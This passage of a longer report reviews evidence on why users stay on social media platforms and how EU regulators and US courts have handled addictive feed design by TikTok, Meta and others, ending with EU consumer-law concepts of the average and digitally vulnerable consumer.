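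Surveys could better isolate the recommender's role by asking separately about messages from friends, videos the person searched for and videos the app chose, and by asking whether the person had meant to stop sooner. Researchers could also ask these questions in a long-running feed experiment. If people with the ranked feed reported more failed attempts to stop than people without it, that would be evidence about the ranking's effect, regardless of what the symptom is called.

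## Evidence on lock-in: why users stay

Besides habit, four things can keep people on a service they would rather leave. The first is that other people use it. A group chat with no ranking can be just as hard to leave for this reason, but a recommender can add to the effect by showing everyone the same trends to talk about. The second is the profile the service has learned, which exists only because of the recommender. The third is stored photos, messages and contacts, which would be a reason to stay even if the service showed posts in date order. The fourth is a default that is hard to change, which can keep people on a particular feed within a service. This depends on the recommender when the default is a ranked feed.

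### The price of leaving alone or together

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of other people's presence by asking American college students to put a price on leaving. The study covered TikTok in July 2023, then Instagram and, for comparison, map apps such as Google Maps. The main results are from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 map users, plus 336 students who didn't use TikTok and 25 who didn't use Instagram.

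Each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money. The offers rose or fell with the student's answers until the researchers knew the student's price to within $20. A computer then drew an offer at random. If a student was selected for the study and the computer's offer exceeded their price, they would deactivate the account and receive that offer. Students did best to answer honestly, because exaggerating their price couldn't raise the payment but could make them miss an offer worth accepting.

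The students did this for three situations. In the first, everyone else at their university kept using the app. In the second, the researchers had also asked all the other participating students to deactivate for money. In the third, the student chose whether all the participants deactivated or none did, and the researchers promised to pay the others just enough to make up for their loss. The student could give up money to make this shutdown happen, so the price could be negative.

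| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price of leaving when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average price of everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Economists usually assume that people who don't use a product lose nothing when others do. If so, the first and third prices would be the same. To see what the gap means, let u(1) be how well off a student is using the app while others use it, and u(0) how well off the student is without it while others use it. Both are relative to nobody using it, which counts as zero. The price of leaving alone is u(1) − u(0), and the price of everyone leaving is u(1). For TikTok,

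u(0) = −24 − 55 = −$79

The average TikTok user in the study would therefore be $79 worse off as the only person without the app than if nobody had it. Using the app reduces that loss to $24. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, because people choose to use a product they would prefer didn't exist. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53. Students who didn't use TikTok would have given up an average of $65 to have the others leave it.

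The average overstates how many Instagram users are trapped. The median user would have needed to be paid about $10 to accept a shutdown, so the average was negative because a minority strongly wanted one.

The second row suggests that a voluntary mass exit would be hard to sustain. Even when the researchers had asked everyone else to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to do the same. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few who could still follow the trends.

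### How far to trust the prices

The mass deactivation never happened. The researchers had said it would happen only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel included about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. They acknowledge that this may be close to deception. Students in the Instagram and map studies put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45%, and the Instagram users who thought it more likely did not give less negative prices.

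Even if the shutdown had happened, only one student would have made the decision for the whole group. A student could therefore express disapproval of Instagram by offering to give up $20, with almost no chance of having to do so. The best reply to this objection is the map comparison, in which users of map apps went through the same procedure and, on average, wanted money to accept a shutdown. But they asked for less when everyone would lose the apps than when only they would, so part of the gap for social media may come from the procedure or a general dislike of technology companies. The drop was significantly larger for Instagram.

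The scales also differed, as only the third price could go below zero, since anyone who wants to leave alone can do so for free. As a check, the researchers assumed that every student who would leave alone without payment would have paid $210 to do so. The average price of leaving alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

Self-selection is harder to deal with. Just 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The average price of an Instagram shutdown among volunteers was −$6, which is close enough to zero that the average among all student users could easily be positive.

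Some TikTok users may also have wanted only a temporary break from the app. While 60% of users would have paid for a month's break with their classmates, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

Among users who preferred a world without the app, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Addiction or poor self-control came up in 33% of the TikTok answers but only 11% of the Instagram ones, which suggests that the feed itself matters more on TikTok. But about a third of each group said that being the only person to leave wouldn't affect them much, so fear of missing out probably doesn't fully explain why they stay.

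In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can gain users by making life worse for people who stay away. For example, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. They also suggest that platforms may design feeds and notifications to increase the fear of missing out, though their experiment didn't test this. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

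A user's friends may account for a fairly small share of a platform's value to that user. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, made similar payment offers to 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. The average user valued a month's access at $78 to $101, depending on the platform. Direct connections explained 23.7% of that value on Facebook and 8.1% on X. The rest could come from strangers' posts, entertainment or the size of the whole platform. These figures don't contradict the students' prices, because a person may get little from each friend's posts and still hate being left out.

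### Starting again with an untrained feed

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models companies that improve their products by learning from customers' data. It distinguishes learning across users, where one person's data improves the service for everyone, from learning within a user, where a person's history improves the service for that person. Learning within a user creates a switching cost even if the user has no friends on the service, because a rival has to start without that history.

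How much a user loses by switching depends on how quickly the rival adapts to them. In an invented example, a feed well adapted to a user provides 10 units of enjoyment a day. A rival would provide 11 once fully adapted, but it starts at 6. If the rival closes 20% of its remaining gap each day, a user who switches makes up the lost enjoyment after 25 days. If it closes 2% a day, this takes about eight months. Users' expectations also matter, because someone who judged the rival by its first day would never switch.

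Some indirect evidence suggests that short-video apps learn users' tastes quickly. TikTok filled up to half of Amnesty's test feeds with sad videos within 20 minutes, and people who donated their TikTok histories finished about 45% of videos whether they were new to the app or had used it for months. But Amnesty's test accounts had one exaggerated interest, and a real person's mix of tastes may take longer to learn. *UniFormer* also keeps a record of each user's interests since they joined the service, which suggests that old data is still useful.

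A platform could directly measure how much a recommendation profile keeps people on the service by erasing it for a random group of established users while leaving their friends and saved posts alone. If the profile matters, some of them should leave or use the service less until their feeds recover. Comparing new accounts with old ones would be less informative, because people who have stayed for years probably like the service more. People who reset their own feeds are also a poor guide, since many of them must already have been unhappy with what they were seeing.

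### Outages and bans

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other services went down worldwide for about six hours. Rehse and Valet (2025), in *Competition Among Digital Services*, tracked thousands of users in Spain and the United States. People switched mostly to other social media and messaging services, and switched more as the outage went on. Those who already used several services switched substantially more than others. They may have had friends on the alternatives, feeds already tailored to them, or the apps already on their phones. Use of rival services was also higher after the outage. Valet warns in ZEW's *Digital Markets Act* that more evidence is needed for reliable conclusions about long-term switching.

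A threatened US ban on TikTok let researchers separate the effect of losing the app from the effect of other people losing it too. In January 2025, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025). They asked how much each user would have to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks if TikTok stayed, if they alone left TikTok, or if the ban removed it for everyone.

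How much people valued Snapchat did not clearly change if they alone left TikTok. The share who valued Snapchat more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone was 15.5 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. The gap was 25 points for Instagram and 16 for YouTube. Users lose TikTok and its learned profile in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from what other people would do. A follow-up survey suggested that what mattered most was friends moving for Snapchat and video creators moving for YouTube.

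TikTok shut down for only about 14 hours, so nobody could observe a lasting move. Bursztyn and colleagues also studied more than 800 University of Chicago students who limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. In some earlier trials, where people left individually, only 9% to 41% of the freed time went to other social apps. The Chicago study had no randomised control group, and two of the researchers hold shares in Nomo, which supplied data.

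These studies suggest that people can replace much of what an app provides fairly quickly, especially if others move too. They are weaker evidence on the value of a learned profile, because many users already had accounts on the rival services. In the ban study, 94% of participants used Instagram and 96% used YouTube.

### Taking data elsewhere

Experiments with temporary deactivation also leave out the loss of stored content. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that they could return at any time and find their posts and contacts unchanged. Someone who permanently deletes an account may lose years of photos and messages, so leaving for good could be harder than deactivating temporarily.

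Data portability, the right to take personal data from one service to another, should make switching easier. The copies that people can request under EU law work well for photos, but exporting a contact list doesn't move the contacts themselves to the new service. A viewing history may not help a rival much either, because a service without the same videos would need another way to work out what they were about. The embeddings that summarise a person's tastes would be even less useful, since their numbers have meaning only within the model that produced them.

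There is little evidence that portability has helped people switch. Donated histories don't show this, because people can donate them without intending to leave. Hagiu and Wright also warn in *Data-enabled learning* that making established companies share data could hurt customers. One possible reason is that a company has less incentive to compete for new users if it must hand over what it learns from them. They think data advantages usually lock people in less than ordinary network effects do.

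If users stay mainly because other people do, interoperability may help more, because it would let someone on a new service exchange messages and posts with friends on the old one. The ACCESS Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require online communication services to allow this, but earlier versions failed to pass.

### A feed choice that did not last

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Facebook and Instagram had one, but Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, said that Meta hid it behind a logo. The group also said that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as messages. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the apps also returned to the profiled feed after a user closed them.

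After Bits of Freedom sued Meta, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company on 2 October 2025 to make its alternative feed easy to find and to keep Dutch users' choice of feed after they closed the app. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains the court's reasoning that choosing this feed takes a deliberate act, and that a user who moves to another part of the app has not decided to undo it. The court found that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy.

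Meta had two weeks to comply or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It said the changes would take six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta introduced the changes for most users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

In its appeal, Meta dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, but said it would contest that finding in a full case. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small downward arrow did not signal the menu of feeds clearly enough. It did not consider the features that users lost when they switched, because Bits of Freedom had not tied a claim to them. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Bits of Freedom tested Meta's compliance for months, and its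 *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had complied on time.

It is unknown how many people will switch to feeds without profiling. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to help it find out how often users do so. Those who switch could spend considerably less time on a platform. When researchers moved Facebook users to a chronological feed in 2020, those users spent a fifth less time on the service.

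Meta may already have the data to answer part of this question. About 4% of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March, while the rest had the new one. If Meta chose that 4% at random, it could compare the two groups to see whether more people leave the ranked feed when their choice lasts, and how much less time they then spend in the app.

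## What regulators' investigations and court trials have found

Unlike outside researchers, regulators and courts can make Meta release a comparison like that. They can demand internal experiments, emails and risk assessments, and lawyers can question executives under oath. This evidence can show what a company measured and how its managers responded, which surveys and test accounts cannot reveal.

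Internal documents presented in investigations and trials are a biased sample, because the people who choose them are trying to prove a case. Suppose a company runs 200 tests of features that have no effect on wellbeing. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten tests will appear to show an effect by chance, and about five of those effects will look harmful. A plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury those five, and the company's lawyer could answer with the five that look beneficial. Both would be citing real test results, even though the features had no effect. Alarming emails need similar care, because a large company's employees write millions of messages, some of which are exaggerations or jokes. An internal document is therefore usually better evidence of what somebody at the company knew or believed than of how its product affects people.

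### The EU's cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to physical and mental wellbeing. If the European Commission suspects that a company has failed to do this, it can issue preliminary findings. The company can then read the Commission's file and reply in writing. A final decision against it can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

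The Commission got its first result on addictive design in 2024. That April, TikTok launched a smaller version of its app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened a case on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had not first assessed whether the scheme might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August, it promised to withdraw them from the EU and not to launch a replacement that got round the promise. The Commission made these commitments legally binding and closed the case after 105 days, without ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law. It turned next to the design of the main feed, which was much harder for TikTok to give up than a new rewards scheme.

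The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about feeds in 2026. In February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out its case against TikTok's main app. In July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made similar allegations against Meta. In November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026) dealt with "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reported the changes the Commission wants in that case.

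| | TikTok, 6 February | Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | TikTok, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised recommendations | The same | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |
| What the company allegedly failed to consider | Minors' use at night; how often people open the app | Minors' use at night; how optimising reels and stories could lead to compulsive use | How the algorithm may lead people into rabbit holes |
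| Alleged faults in existing tools | Time limits are easy to dismiss; parental controls take time and skill | The same; safety tips on a separate page do too little | The "not interested" button does not reduce how often harmful content appears |
| Changes demanded | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; make the recommender less engagement-oriented | Give more weight to explicit preferences; stop relying on viewing time; make controls easier to reach |

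In the two addictive-design cases, the Commission drew on the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, and their answers to its questions. It also reviewed published research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Its public summaries give no figures from the internal data, so outsiders cannot check how strong that part of the evidence is.

A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November, the company told Chan's news agency, the Associated Press, that the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

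### How well the evidence supports the Commission

The criticism of time-management tools is convincing. In *Digital Addiction*, many people set their own limits and then extended them when they ran out. In October 2024, National Public Radio reported on passages that Kentucky's lawyers had failed to redact properly in a lawsuit against TikTok. According to those passages, the company had tested a time-limit tool on teenagers and found that their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. That is a drop of 1.4%, compared with 16% for the limits in *Digital Addiction*. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context. Later versions of the tool may work better, but a 90-second reduction is hard to consider a success in any context.

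Companies have good reason to monitor night-time use and how often people open the app, but they cannot tell from this data which users are dependent. Yang and colleagues' model, which used similar data, was only moderately good at identifying people who scored highly for addiction. A company could still use the data to decide which users to study more closely, for instance by surveying teenagers who often watch after midnight.

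The Commission has less direct evidence for its claim that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay put the brain into "autopilot mode". Experiments on habit and self-control make something like this plausible, but the main feed experiments did not test either feature separately. TikTok and Meta have probably run such tests. If the Commission has the results, publishing them would do more to settle the question than citing general research on addiction.

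### TikTok's assessment of rabbit holes

The Commission's explanation of rabbit holes resembles the theory that recommenders mistake behaviour for preference. If someone repeatedly watches or likes distressing videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Amnesty International and other outside auditors had already seen this in test accounts. The Commission's case also concerns whether TikTok properly examined the problem itself.

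Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's risk report for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly watching similar videos, which it called "Concentrated Content", might harm people's wellbeing even if each video followed its rules. It rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also included extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category as medium-high risk before safeguards and medium after them.

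TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to stop the feed from showing a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company did not publish how much repetition these models allow. Its evidence for the lower rating included the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so removal figures cannot show whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people used its control tools, but not how using them changed their feeds.

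A more useful measure would be the number of people who receive, say, ten or more sad videos in an hour, with and without the dispersion models. TikTok could get this from a randomised test, although it might have to leave the models off briefly for some adults.

Meeting the demand that TikTok stop relying on viewing time would directly change how it ranks videos. It would reverse the order of the two clips in the worked example of a ranking score, and remove the main signal that filled Jamie and colleagues' test feeds with mental-health videos. But people can also like distressing videos, and the Commission lists likes among the signals that lead to rabbit holes. Removing viewing time would therefore help people who watch upsetting videos without liking them more than it would help someone who keeps liking posts about extreme diets.

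None of these three cases has produced a final decision. The November findings were the fifth set in the Commission's wider case against TikTok, and the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May notes that an earlier part of that case, about advertising transparency, ended with binding commitments in December 2025.

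### Whether the law names such a duty

Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the Digital Services Act may not give the Commission the power to demand these changes. Under EU law, an authority can punish a company only for breaking a rule that was clear enough for the company to know what it had to do. Articles 34 and 35 require large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and refer to changes to interfaces and recommender systems. They do not define addictive design or refer to autoplay or infinite scroll, so a company could have read them carefully in 2023 without concluding that it had to turn off autoplay by default.

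The Commission has not published guidelines on addictive design that could close this gap, although Article 35(3) lets it issue guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation. The courts have not made the duty much clearer either. In a 2025 judgment in a case brought by Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt measurable criteria like those in financial regulation. Morgan expects the lack of guidance to be decisive if TikTok or Meta challenges a final decision in court.

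Morgan accepts that compulsive use is a serious harm and that action is overdue. He reads the Commission's preliminary findings as an opening offer in a negotiation. The Commission took about 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a final decision in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide the first TikTok case in July 2027 and the Meta case in December 2027, and appeals could add years. A company might prefer to offer design changes that the Commission can make binding, as TikTok did over TikTok Lite. The Commission would then get changes without having to prove in court that it was entitled to demand them.

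There is a good case that the EU's Digital Services Act covers addictive design. Article 34 explicitly requires platforms to consider how the design of their recommender systems affects systemic risks, and the Act's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. The preamble creates no duties of its own, but courts use preambles to interpret the law, and this one makes it hard for a platform to say that it could not have foreseen the issue. An open-ended duty is also useful because a company could comply with a ban on only autoplay and infinite scroll, then introduce something equally hard to resist.

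These arguments support the Commission's case on the duty to assess risk better than its case on the duty to make a particular change. Both companies could reasonably have known that they should assess the risk of compulsive use, and a company that ignored its own data on children's night-time use would have a weak defence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend turning off features such as autoplay by default, although they come under a different article. There are no equivalent guidelines for adults, so a court could uphold the findings on risk assessment and still reject a demand to redesign the feed for everyone. The proposed Digital Fairness Act may settle part of this by naming such features in legislation.

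### American investigations and lawsuits

In December 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used its compulsory powers to order nine social media and video companies to explain how they collected and used personal data. The companies included Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The FTC's staff report, *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), found that the companies gathered very large amounts of data, used it in automated systems that recommended content and targeted ads, and gave people little control over this. Their answers described practices in 2019 and 2020, so the report is now mainly of historical interest. The answers confirmed that profiling was routine, but FTC staff did not measure whether it made anyone dependent.

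Most of the newer American evidence comes from lawsuits. US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have focused on how companies design their apps and what they tell the public about safety. These are the main outcomes of 2026:

| Date | Case | Outcome | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico v. Meta, jury | $375 million penalty | Meta misrepresented the safety of its services |
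| 25 March | Kaley v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles jury | $6 million | Both companies' negligence harmed one woman |
| May | Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | Settlement | No verdict |
| 6 August | New Mexico v. Meta, judge | $567 million and design orders | Meta created a public nuisance |
| 26 August | 47 states v. Meta | $17 billion settlement and design changes | No verdict |
| 30 October and 2 November | Second Los Angeles test trial | Meta and Snap settled | No verdict |

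### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said that her addiction to social media began in childhood and made her mental health worse. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their apps and failed to warn of the dangers, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). AP (2026) reported that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok had settled before the trial.

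The jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm to Kaley. In California, this means a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. The jury could therefore accept that Kaley had other serious problems and still find the companies liable.

The dispute was largely about those other problems. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who specialises in addiction, testified for Kaley that social media can be addictive. Meta's lawyers did not deny that Kaley had struggled, but they pointed to a turbulent home life and argued that she had turned to the apps to cope. It is also difficult to tell from the surveys whether the problems or the app use came first. The question is harder to answer for one person, because nobody can observe what would have happened to her without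 Instagram. A randomised trial can estimate an average effect across thousands of people, but jurors have to rely on one person's history and witnesses' interpretations of it.

Meta replied publicly that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a reasonable warning against simple explanations, but it does not answer the legal question, because an app can be a substantial factor in a harm that has many causes.

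The jurors' opinion of the witnesses may also have mattered. They did not find Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. His credibility is relevant to what the company knew, but much less relevant to whether autoplay affected a particular child.

In June, the trial judge refused to order a new trial (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*) or overturn the verdict (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. For now, the verdict establishes that two companies are liable to one plaintiff. Other juries do not have to follow it, although it probably affects what companies will pay to settle similar claims. The verdict doesn't separate the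 effect of personalised ranking from that of other features, such as notifications and endless scrolling.

### New Mexico's two rulings

The New Mexico jury instead had to decide whether Meta had misled the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people, as the state's attorney general alleged. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. A company can break a law against deception by misrepresenting its product's risks, even if the product is less harmful than critics believe. The verdict is therefore better evidence about Meta's public statements than about the effects of its feeds.

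Judge Bryan Biedscheid dealt with those effects in a second phase without a jury. After three weeks of testimony, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a claim that governments have traditionally brought over blocked roads or polluted water. ABC News reports that he found Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its services longer. He also found that they had made depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm more common among young people and had raised their risk of suicide.

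Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water, and that young people in the state also used other companies' platforms, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Biedscheid compared the company to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its site, because families, schools, hospitals and police have to deal with the consequences.

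The judge's conclusion about causation is the broadest in any of these proceedings. It goes further than the published experiments, which did not test whether particular design features raise a state's rates of self-harm or eating disorders. He had to decide which side's evidence was more convincing, a lower standard than most scientists would want before considering the question settled. Meta has said it will appeal.

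The $567 million is the cost of a plan to reduce harm, including $420 million for treatment. It is not an estimate of the harm done by addictive design, and the case also covered the sexual exploitation of children. For five years, Meta must limit teenagers' monthly use of Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico and restrict their notifications, among other measures.

In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found in September that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech and other matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The following month, a court ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). That case was about deceiving users over privacy, so the penalty is not evidence about dependence.

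### What the companies knew

Tennessee's own case against Meta went to trial in July. The state's attorney general told the jury that Meta's research had revealed harms to teenagers but that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. The state relied heavily on internal documents (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*).

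According to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*, Meta's top data scientist for Instagram testified that the goal was to increase teenagers' "sessions", meaning visits to the app, rather than the time they spent there. He admitted that time had been rising as well. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this goal some support, but only until opening the app becomes automatic. Trying to increase teenagers' visits may also strengthen the habit of opening the app automatically, so the distinction between sessions and time is a weaker defence than it sounds.

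A Meta safety executive told the same jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. Many researchers would accept that wording, but it does not mean the problem is small.

Meta also argued that it had no reason to harm its users. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits (Law360, *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). Facebook's two-year test of removing its quality rules supports his claim, but those rules mostly targeted poor content such as clickbait. Nobody has shown that helping contented users leave sooner also increases a company's long-run earnings.

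In 2020, Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen on a study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to a court filing in lawsuits by school districts, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, participants felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and its staff wrote that negative media coverage had influenced participants' answers. The company told Reuters that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

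The objection is fair because people who give up Facebook for a study can guess what the researchers hope to find. But the 2020 election trial, whose design reduced this problem, also found a small improvement in mood, so the direction of the earlier result was probably right. Meta took part in that trial too, and the researchers published the results, which is evidence against the idea that the company suppressed all such research. Still, the filing suggests that by 2020 Meta had imperfect experimental evidence of harm and decided not to pursue the earlier study.

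The school districts also criticised how Meta reported a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users. According to their filing, the company's researchers classed 3.1% of respondents as having severe problems with their use and another 55% as having mild ones. The researchers' paper, published the next year, gave only the 3.1%, which made problems look rarer than they were in the company's own data. But calling all 58% addicted would be at least as misleading, since "mild" problems could include occasionally staying up too late.

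Kentucky's complaint against TikTok also overstates its evidence. The company had apparently found that people form a habit after watching 260 videos. The state assumed that a video could last eight seconds and concluded that an average user was likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. The median participant in Zannettou and colleagues' study spent about 18 seconds on each video, so 260 videos would take that person 78 minutes, spread over nearly three days. More importantly, a habit is not an addiction. The 260-video figure is good evidence that TikTok studied how quickly people form habits on its app, but the claim that users become addicted in under 35 minutes is the state's interpretation.

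### Settlements

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying and lawyers expected to question Zuckerberg. The payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue and exceeds the roughly $12 billion that the Commission could fine the company on the same revenue.

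Under the proposed deal, Meta will put a "hard cap" on children's daily use of Instagram and Facebook and add pauses. It will also stop push notifications during weekday school hours, limit features such as "like" counts, and strengthen age checks and parental controls. A cap that children cannot dismiss goes beyond the tools the Commission criticised and addresses the main weakness of the voluntary limits in *Digital Addiction*. Children could still move to other apps when their time runs out, as many adults did after leaving Facebook.

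A settlement of this size shows that Meta considered the trial risky or expensive, perhaps because it feared a larger award, more damaging publicity or years of further litigation. But the jury never decided whether the states' allegations were true. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, said after the deal that Meta had for years deceived the public about addictive features, which remains an allegation by the states.

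The second Los Angeles test trial ended in settlements, so it did not show whether another jury would agree with the first. The two plaintiffs blamed features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count the days in a row that two friends have exchanged messages on Snapchat, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection, and its *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled the following Monday.

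Some settlements may deepen a plaintiff's reliance on the company it sued. The school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, one of more than 1,600 suing social media companies, settled in May, shortly before its trial. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) criticises its agreement with Google and YouTube for further establishing Google's products in the district's schools and releasing the company from responsibility for any future harm they cause there. She advises other districts to refuse such terms.

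## Vulnerable consumers and the law that protects them

The Los Angeles jury had to decide how two apps had affected one particular woman. Under EU consumer law, courts usually judge a company's practice by how it would affect the decisions of a hypothetical "average consumer", which saves them from examining each customer's circumstances. This test suits recommender systems badly because each user gets a different feed, and the users who respond most strongly may be nothing like the average.

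### The average consumer

The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care people can expect from an honest trader and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. Judges can decide how such a person would react without commissioning a survey. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions.

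If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as students, courts consider its effect on the average student. A further rule protects clearly identifiable groups whose members are especially susceptible because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", a list that does not include debt, grief or exhaustion. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of only such a group, and the company could have foreseen this, courts consider its effect on the average member of that group.

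Suppose a shopping app sends a late-night offer to 100,000 customers. For 98,000 of them, it raises the chance of a purchase from 5% to 6%. The other 2,000 are in financial trouble or haven't slept, and their chance rises from 5% to 35%. The offer produces 980 extra sales in the first group and 600 in the second, so 2% of the customers account for 38% of the extra sales. (These numbers are invented.) A judge with the average consumer in mind might still see nothing wrong, because most customers barely react. The company could also say truthfully that it had never identified a vulnerable group, because its model only predicted who would buy.

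### Digital vulnerability

*EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a report by Helberger, Lynskey, Micklitz and colleagues for the European consumer organisation BEUC, traces vulnerability to the relationship between company and customer rather than to the traits the directive uses to identify weaker consumers. The company designs the interface, records every response and can test thousands of variations, while the customer sees only one screen and doesn't know what other people are offered. The company can therefore search for the times and messages that work best on each person. Since anybody can be tired, lonely or short of money, anybody can become an easy target, a condition the report calls "digital vulnerability".

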